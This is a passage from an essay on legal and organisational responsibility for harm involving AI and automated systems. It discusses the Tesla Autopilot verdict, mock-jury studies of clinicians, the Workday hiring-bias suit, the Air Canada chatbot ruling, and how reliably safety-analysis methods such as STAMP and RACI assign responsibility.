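| Compensation for the victims | About $129 million | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages, meant to punish | $200 million | $200 million |
| Both | About $329 million | About $243 million |

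The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault but nearly three-quarters of the damages. The fault percentages divided only the compensation. Punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, and the jury awarded them against Tesla alone.

The case against Tesla rested partly on what it had led drivers to believe. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge mentioned in a pretrial opinion a 2016 commercial in which a Tesla appears to drive itself. The commercial states that the person in the driver's seat is there "only for legal reasons", and it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. In STAMP's terms, a maker that exaggerates what its system can do gives drivers an incorrect process model. McGee still had a duty to watch the road, but Tesla had suggested that he didn't need to, even though it relied on him to do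 so.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury which found the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing Tesla. That doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because a party with a smaller share of the fault may still have behaved worse. The foundation also denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible, which is the more important dispute.

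Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) also opposes product liability law that would require car makers to adopt features that aren't industry standard. An appeals court that agreed could remove most or all of Tesla's liability while leaving the driver's 67% share of responsibility unchanged.

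The jury also depended on evidence that Tesla held. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without records of what a system did, a jury has little evidence to weigh against the user's visible mistake.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

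Comparable verdicts about medical AI are scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's choice of drug dose harmed a patient. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI. A doctor whose AI recommended the standard dose was therefore safer following the advice, but rejecting a recommendation for an unusual dose didn't offer the same protection.

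Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what they learned about the AI:

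| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the cases it calls normal | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 49% |

The difference in participants' judgments between no AI and an AI that also missed the bleed could be due to chance. Participants were much harsher when the AI had found it. The lung cancer results followed the same pattern, except that the error rates made no significant difference.

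If real jurors react similarly, a clinician who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alarm will be in a worse legal position than one who misses sepsis when no alarm sounds. That would give clinicians a reason to treat after every alarm, even on a ward where most alarms are false. Telling jurors the share of false alarms might help, so hospitals have a legal as well as a medical reason to measure it.

These experiments support only part of the liability-sink idea. Participants didn't blame the radiologist significantly more when an AI made the same mistake, so they weren't simply punishing the nearest human for the machine's error. They judged only the clinician, and might have assigned some fault to the vendor or the hospital if they could have divided it by percentage, as the Florida jury did. Real jurors also hear experts and lawyers, and discuss the case before they decide.

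### A vendor that says it made no decisions

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the opposite question, whether a developer can answer for its customers' decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and says that every employer rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

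Workday replied that American employment law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Mobley hadn't shown Workday to be an employment agency. But the relevant laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and an outside company can become an agent by taking over a traditional employer function such as rejecting applicants. The court had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, and if they were, Workday's software did more than apply its customers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

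Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor isn't covered either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The court called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". This gap differs from Matthias's because the vendor knows what it has done, so a legal definition can close it.

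The order is also relevant to practitioners, who in this case are recruiters. An earlier appeal decision held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under two of these laws, because they have limited resources and their employers can control them. The court found that neither reason applied to Workday. Employment law can thus shield individual recruiters from personal liability while allowing claims against the organisations involved.

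The case has grown since, but no court has decided whether the software discriminates:

- In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this as a low bar.
- In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so it doesn't have to hand them over, as Law360 reported.
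- Later that month Judge Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state. According to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, she also kept a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in a person's work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
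- On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's latest arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two different companies built the disputed features, which customers switch on and configure. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. This weakens any inference of discrimination from rejections alone, but the reports aren't a random sample and can't rule out discrimination.

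If Workday loses, its customers could also be liable for the same rejections. Sellers notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers responsible for checking tools that others supply. The ruling on privilege makes it harder to work out what Workday and the employer each contributed, because it keeps Workday's own tests from the people who say the software harmed them.

### Blaming the machine

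Air Canada tried a different defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot.

The British Columbia tribunal that heard the claim thought Air Canada's defence amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted by Low, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot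 accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and Air Canada said it would comply.

The February 2024 decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings don't bind the courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have had a learned component. The tribunal also didn't consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

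California has since written a similar rule into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else shares the fault.

The law therefore rules out one excuse without making anyone liable. A vendor couldn't defend itself by saying that its sepsis model had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, which is the core of Matthias's argument. It could also blame the hospital's threshold. Workday could still use its main defence under such a rule, since that defence attributes the decisions to employers, not to the AI.

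### What each view would have predicted

The table compares these outcomes with the predictions each view most naturally supports. The predictions were reconstructed after the outcomes were known, which makes a good fit easier to find. STAMP's predictions are the loosest, because Leveson didn't design it to forecast verdicts.

| Case | RACI | STAMP | Sceptics | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
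| Tempe | The driver for watching the road; an Uber manager for removing the second person | The driver and the managers who set her task | The driver takes the blame | Driver convicted; Uber settled |
| Florida | The driver for driving; Tesla for design and marketing | Both, since Tesla influenced what the driver believed | The driver takes the blame | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% plus punitive damages; appeal pending |
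| Workday | The employer, which owns the hiring decision | Whoever controls the screening, probably both | Recruiters take the blame, or nobody does | Vendor must defend the claim; no finding of discrimination |
| Air Canada | The airline | The airline | Nobody, because the chatbot acted alone | Airline liable |

RACI identifies sensible duties in all four cases, but it doesn't show how much responsibility each party bears. A chart could record that McGee was accountable for driving and Tesla for its marketing, but a jury would still have to decide how much each contributed to the death. Courts also don't follow RACI's rule that only one party may be accountable. In Tempe, a chart would have made an Uber manager accountable, but no Uber manager answered in court.

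STAMP fits the NTSB's findings best, including the missing warning, the unwatched recordings and the regulator's weak oversight. It fits the Florida verdict fairly well and the criminal case in Tempe badly. The sceptics' claims also fit only some of the cases. Elish's moral crumple zone describes Tempe, where the person with the least power over the system's design received the only conviction. In Florida the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but the company faces the larger bill. The other two claimants sued organisations, not individual staff.

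The kind of forum explains these differences at least as well as any of the three views. Prosecutors in Arizona had to identify a crime, and found that easier to do in the driver's actions than in a series of company decisions. Claimants in civil cases want compensation, so they pursue organisations that can pay it. A hospital that wants to know who will answer for a missed case of sepsis should therefore ask which forum will hear the complaint, as well as who is marked Accountable in the RACI chart.

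Four cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is common. *Benavides* shows that a jury can hold the maker liable even when the driver was distracted, unless the appeal succeeds. It can't show how often juries divide the fault, because few such cases reach a jury. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine and the car's driver died. The judge had allowed the suit to proceed on claims that Tesla misled buyers. Tesla had settled another fatal case in June 2026, and the report describes settling shortly before trial as the company's usual practice.

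Companies have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so published verdicts may understate how often makers end up paying. Insurers' records of settled claims would be a better sample, but the terms of settlements like this one are confidential.

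## Whether analysts using these methods agree

A vendor and a hospital that disagree about who is responsible for a missed case of sepsis could each hire an analyst to apply STAMP. One analyst might find fault with the vendor's update and the other with the hospital's threshold. If both followed the method correctly, it can't settle the dispute.

### Agreement and accuracy

A method is reliable if analysts who apply it to the same system get the same result, and valid if that result matches the real hazards. Two analysts may agree that an alert missed a case because of its threshold, but both are wrong if the score was low because the alert never received the blood results.

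Validity is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a system's real hazards. Researchers usually compare an analysis with one by experts, who can also be wrong. An experiment could show that retesting the threshold would have prevented the missed case, but who should have been responsible for retesting it is partly a question of fairness, and experts can't supply a correct answer to that. Researchers can measure only whether analysts agree on that part.

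In one study, participants used STPA and two other risk assessment methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, on two occasions. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. The reliability test compared participants' results with their own earlier ones, so it doesn't show whether different analysts would agree.

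### Thirty analysts and one crash

An experiment on the Uber crash in Tempe, described in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), comes closer to testing agreement about responsibility. Researchers trained 30 safety practitioners in three accident analysis methods and asked them to apply each one. For CAST, the accident analysis method based on STAMP, participants received a control structure with 14 control and feedback links and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. They placed the factors on the links and classified each as a type of control or feedback failure.

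The other two methods were AcciMap, which places factors on levels from equipment up to government and draws the connections between them, and AcciNet, which places factors on a network of tasks. Participants repeated all three analyses four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, and compared the analyses of ten experienced participants with one another.

They scored agreement with a correlation coefficient. If H is the number of choices both analysts made, M and FA are the choices only one of them made, and CR is the number of options both rejected, then

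score = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

Identical analyses score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose two analysts each put every one of the 17 factors on a single link and agree about ten of them. There are 17 × 14 = 238 possible placements, so H is 10, M and FA are 7 each, and CR is 214. The score is 0.56. Analysts who guessed would agree on about one factor. The researchers wanted at least 0.8, and no method reached it:

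| Method | Agreement between analysts (median) | Agreement with own earlier analysis (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| AcciMap | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Analysts using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than analysts using the other methods did. In a typical comparison, two analysts shared about 61% of their placements and 56% of their classifications. They shared more than 80% of their placements in only 16% of comparisons, and more than 80% of their classifications in only 3%.

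These scores probably overstate how much analysts would agree in practice, because the researchers supplied the control structure and the list of factors. They acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn the structure themselves. In a real dispute, the vendor's analyst and the hospital's would each draw their own, and they might disagree about whether to include the vendor as a controller of the threshold. But only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high beforehand, so specialists might agree more.

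The right-hand column of the table is perhaps more worrying than the left. Participants agreed with their own earlier CAST analyses about as little as the experienced participants agreed with each other, although the columns cover different groups and can't be compared closely. When someone classifies the same failure differently a month later, with no new facts, it is probably because the categories are unclear or the person is guessing. Better definitions and training could reduce that kind of disagreement, but they would help less when two analysts hold different views about what a vendor owes its customers.

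The experiment also measured agreement about links, which can differ from agreement about who is responsible. Two analysts could assign Uber's failure to check its camera footage to different links that both start with Uber's managers, and so name the same party. If they assigned it to the link between the regulator and Uber, they might hold the regulator responsible too. The published scores don't separate these cases.

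In a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, which the same paper summarises, three teams used AcciMap on the same material. The teams agreed more on factors involving the people and processes closest to the event than on organisational factors, and the number of causal connections they drew ranged from 15 to 31. If CAST has the same weakness, analysts will agree more readily about what the clinician did than about the vendor's and the hospital's management. That could make the clinician look more responsible simply because the evidence about them is easier to agree on.

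### Whether the findings are right

In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis, using the same three accident methods. All three methods performed moderately and about equally well, and Hulme and colleagues concluded that none had satisfactory validity.

STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023). Four analysts each applied a different method to a hypothetical workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the best overall correlation. But because only one analyst used each method, the results may reflect differences between the analysts rather than the methods.

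Both studies used a benchmark that people had produced through analysis. A stronger test would compare the hazards analysts predicted before a system went into use with the incidents that followed. That test would still be incomplete, because hazards that people predicted and then prevented would not appear among the incidents.

### How much depends on the choice of method

Two organisations have to agree on a method before they can agree on findings, and either may prefer a method that suits it. The main alternative to STPA is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts examine a system's parts one at a time to identify how each could fail and what would happen if it did. A vendor whose model worked as specified might favour FMEA, while a hospital harmed by a mismatch between a sound model and a sound threshold would probably prefer STPA.

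The evidence that STPA finds more than other techniques is mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took beginners longer. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use. The researchers measured effectiveness by counting distinct requirements, so a longer list scored higher whether or not its items mattered.

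In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Their findings were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. This single case study doesn't show that FMEA would catch the sepsis mismatch, but it is evidence against assuming that a part-by-part analysis misses most of what STPA finds.

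FMEA depends on judgement too. Sulaman and colleagues describe a version in which analysts rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the ratings to set priorities. Small differences in the ratings can more than double the result. An analyst who rates a failure 4, 3 and 3 gets 36, while a colleague who rates it one point higher on each scale gets 80.

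After an accident, the choice of method may affect the findings even more. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between the two analyses that used STAMP and by 38% between the two that used AcciMap. Across the two methods, the overlap was only 8%. Part of the difference may come from how each method divides up and words the same facts, and the percentages are rough because there were only two analyses per method. Still, as in the Uber experiment, STAMP's more structured approach seems to bring analysts closer to agreement.

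Experts also disagree about which method is best. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Uber crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* and recommended AcciMap, although they found that STAMP also covered every level of the system. Some of their criteria came from Jens Rasmussen's work, on which AcciMap is based, and others relied on their own ratings of how practical each method was. They also warned that AcciMap's lack of a built-in classification scheme could make results less consistent between analysts. The later experiment supports this warning: analysts typically shared only about 27% of the connections they drew with AcciMap.

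### The evidence for RACI

None of these studies tested RACI. Kacianka and Pretschner write that practical tools like it don't build on "a sophisticated body of scientific literature". They still consider RACI important because it lets people express their understanding of accountability in their organisation. If the research is still as thin as they describe, the claim that a RACI chart reduces gaps or errors rests on experience and argument, without controlled comparisons of teams with and without one.

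Smith and Erwin want the group making a RACI chart to discuss its differences until everyone agrees, so agreement within the group cannot show that the method is reliable. To test reliability, a researcher would have to ask two separate groups to chart the same work and compare the results. The Munich researchers reached opposite verdicts on the Uber crash, which suggests that even the same people can apply RACI in different ways.

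AcciNet offers indirect evidence on whether analysts would agree about which row of a chart a failure belongs to, because it also assigns failures to tasks. Analysts typically shared 49% of these assignments, compared with 61% of the links in CAST. The comparison is uneven because AcciNet had more factors and more places to put them, but the result gives no reason to expect that agreement will be easy.

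### More analysts, human or artificial

Rismani and colleagues concede that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the results of PHASE. One of them did the step-by-step analysis for all three case studies, and the others reviewed it. They also admit that the method's flexibility lets a careless analyst leave out social factors. They recommend using a diverse group of analysts and cross-checking their lists, and they want industry standards for what counts as a good analysis.

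Pooling analyses seems to help find hazards. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly, but that validity improved significantly when their analyses were combined. Some apparent false alarms also turned out to be credible risks. However, the paper on the Uber experiment points out that combining unreliable analyses adds up their errors as well as their correct findings.

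When a hospital pools several analysts' lists of hazards, it can reasonably accept a few false alarms, because an extra hazard just takes some time to check. Pooling works less well for responsibility. If one analyst names the vendor and another names the hospital, the combined answer is "both", which leaves the dispute unresolved.

Language models make extra analyses very cheap. In their analysis of the trail app, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suggest hazards for every loss on their list. This took a few minutes and cost less than $2. People still had to decide how finely to divide the hazards and which controls were worth having. Hong and colleagues didn't measure how many of the suggestions were correct or how many hazards the model missed, so their analysis shows that the model can save work but not that it makes the results more reliable.

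Today's models are far more capable, and a team could run one 20 times to see which findings recur. But recurring findings might only reflect the model's tendencies. If the vendor and the hospital used the same model, they could agree because it missed the same problems for both. Its analysis would also depend on the description of the system it received, and each side would probably describe its own role favourably.

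### Using an analysis as evidence

Disagreement between analysts matters least in a contract, because the vendor and the hospital need to agree only once and can do so before anything goes wrong. They could draw the control structure together, agree on the duties, attach both to the contract and specify who must redo the analysis after an update. As with car makers and their suppliers, the duties would then be binding even if another analyst might have assigned them differently. The agreed list could still be incomplete, so the contract should also provide for hazards that nobody foresaw.

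An auditor should treat a finished STPA or RACI chart as evidence that someone looked for problems, not proof that they found them all. The auditor can check many of its claims without relying on the analyst's judgment, such as whether the hospital can refuse an update, whether anyone sends missed cases to the vendor, and whether the person marked Accountable knows they have that role. For the rest, the auditor could have a second analyst redo part of the work without seeing the first version. PHASE's explicit list of losses makes omissions easier to notice and challenge.

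In court, a single analyst's conclusion about who was responsible deserves little weight, particularly if one side paid for it. With agreement as low as in the Uber experiment, the other side could probably find a competent analyst who would place several of the failures elsewhere. The facts an analysis uncovers are more useful. If an analyst says the vendor never told the hospital about a change in the scores, emails and release notes can confirm or refute it. A signed RACI chart is good evidence of what the parties agreed, but poor evidence that the accountable party had the power to prevent the harm.

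### A direct test

Researchers could adapt the Uber experiment to measure agreement about responsibility. They might recruit 60 safety analysts and give them all the same description of the sepsis alert. Twenty would draw up a RACI matrix, 20 would carry out an STPA and 20 would use no set method. All 60 would work alone, without a ready-made diagram. Each would then read accounts of 20 incidents and name the party that had the duty to prevent each one: the vendor, the hospital, the clinician or nobody.

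Raw agreement would overstate the result, because analysts sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts name the same party in 70% of incidents. Each names the vendor in 50% of incidents, the hospital in 30% and the clinician in 20%. By chance they would agree in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of incidents, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52.

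Half of each group should believe that the vendor hired them, and the other half that the hospital did. If analysts on the same side agreed much more than analysts on opposite sides, the method would be allowing them to favour their clients. A method that could settle disputes would keep that difference small and produce more agreement than the analysts reached without a method.

Two additions would help explain the results. Another group could start from a finished control structure, to show how much of the disagreement comes from analysts drawing it differently. Everyone could also repeat the exercise a month later, to distinguish people who hold different principles from people whose answers are inconsistent.

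The researchers could also test part of validity by taking some of the incidents from a simulated ward and rerunning each one with a single party acting differently, as in the Munich group's causal test. This would identify analysts who had assigned the duty to someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. If several parties could have prevented it, the simulation couldn't determine which of them should have.
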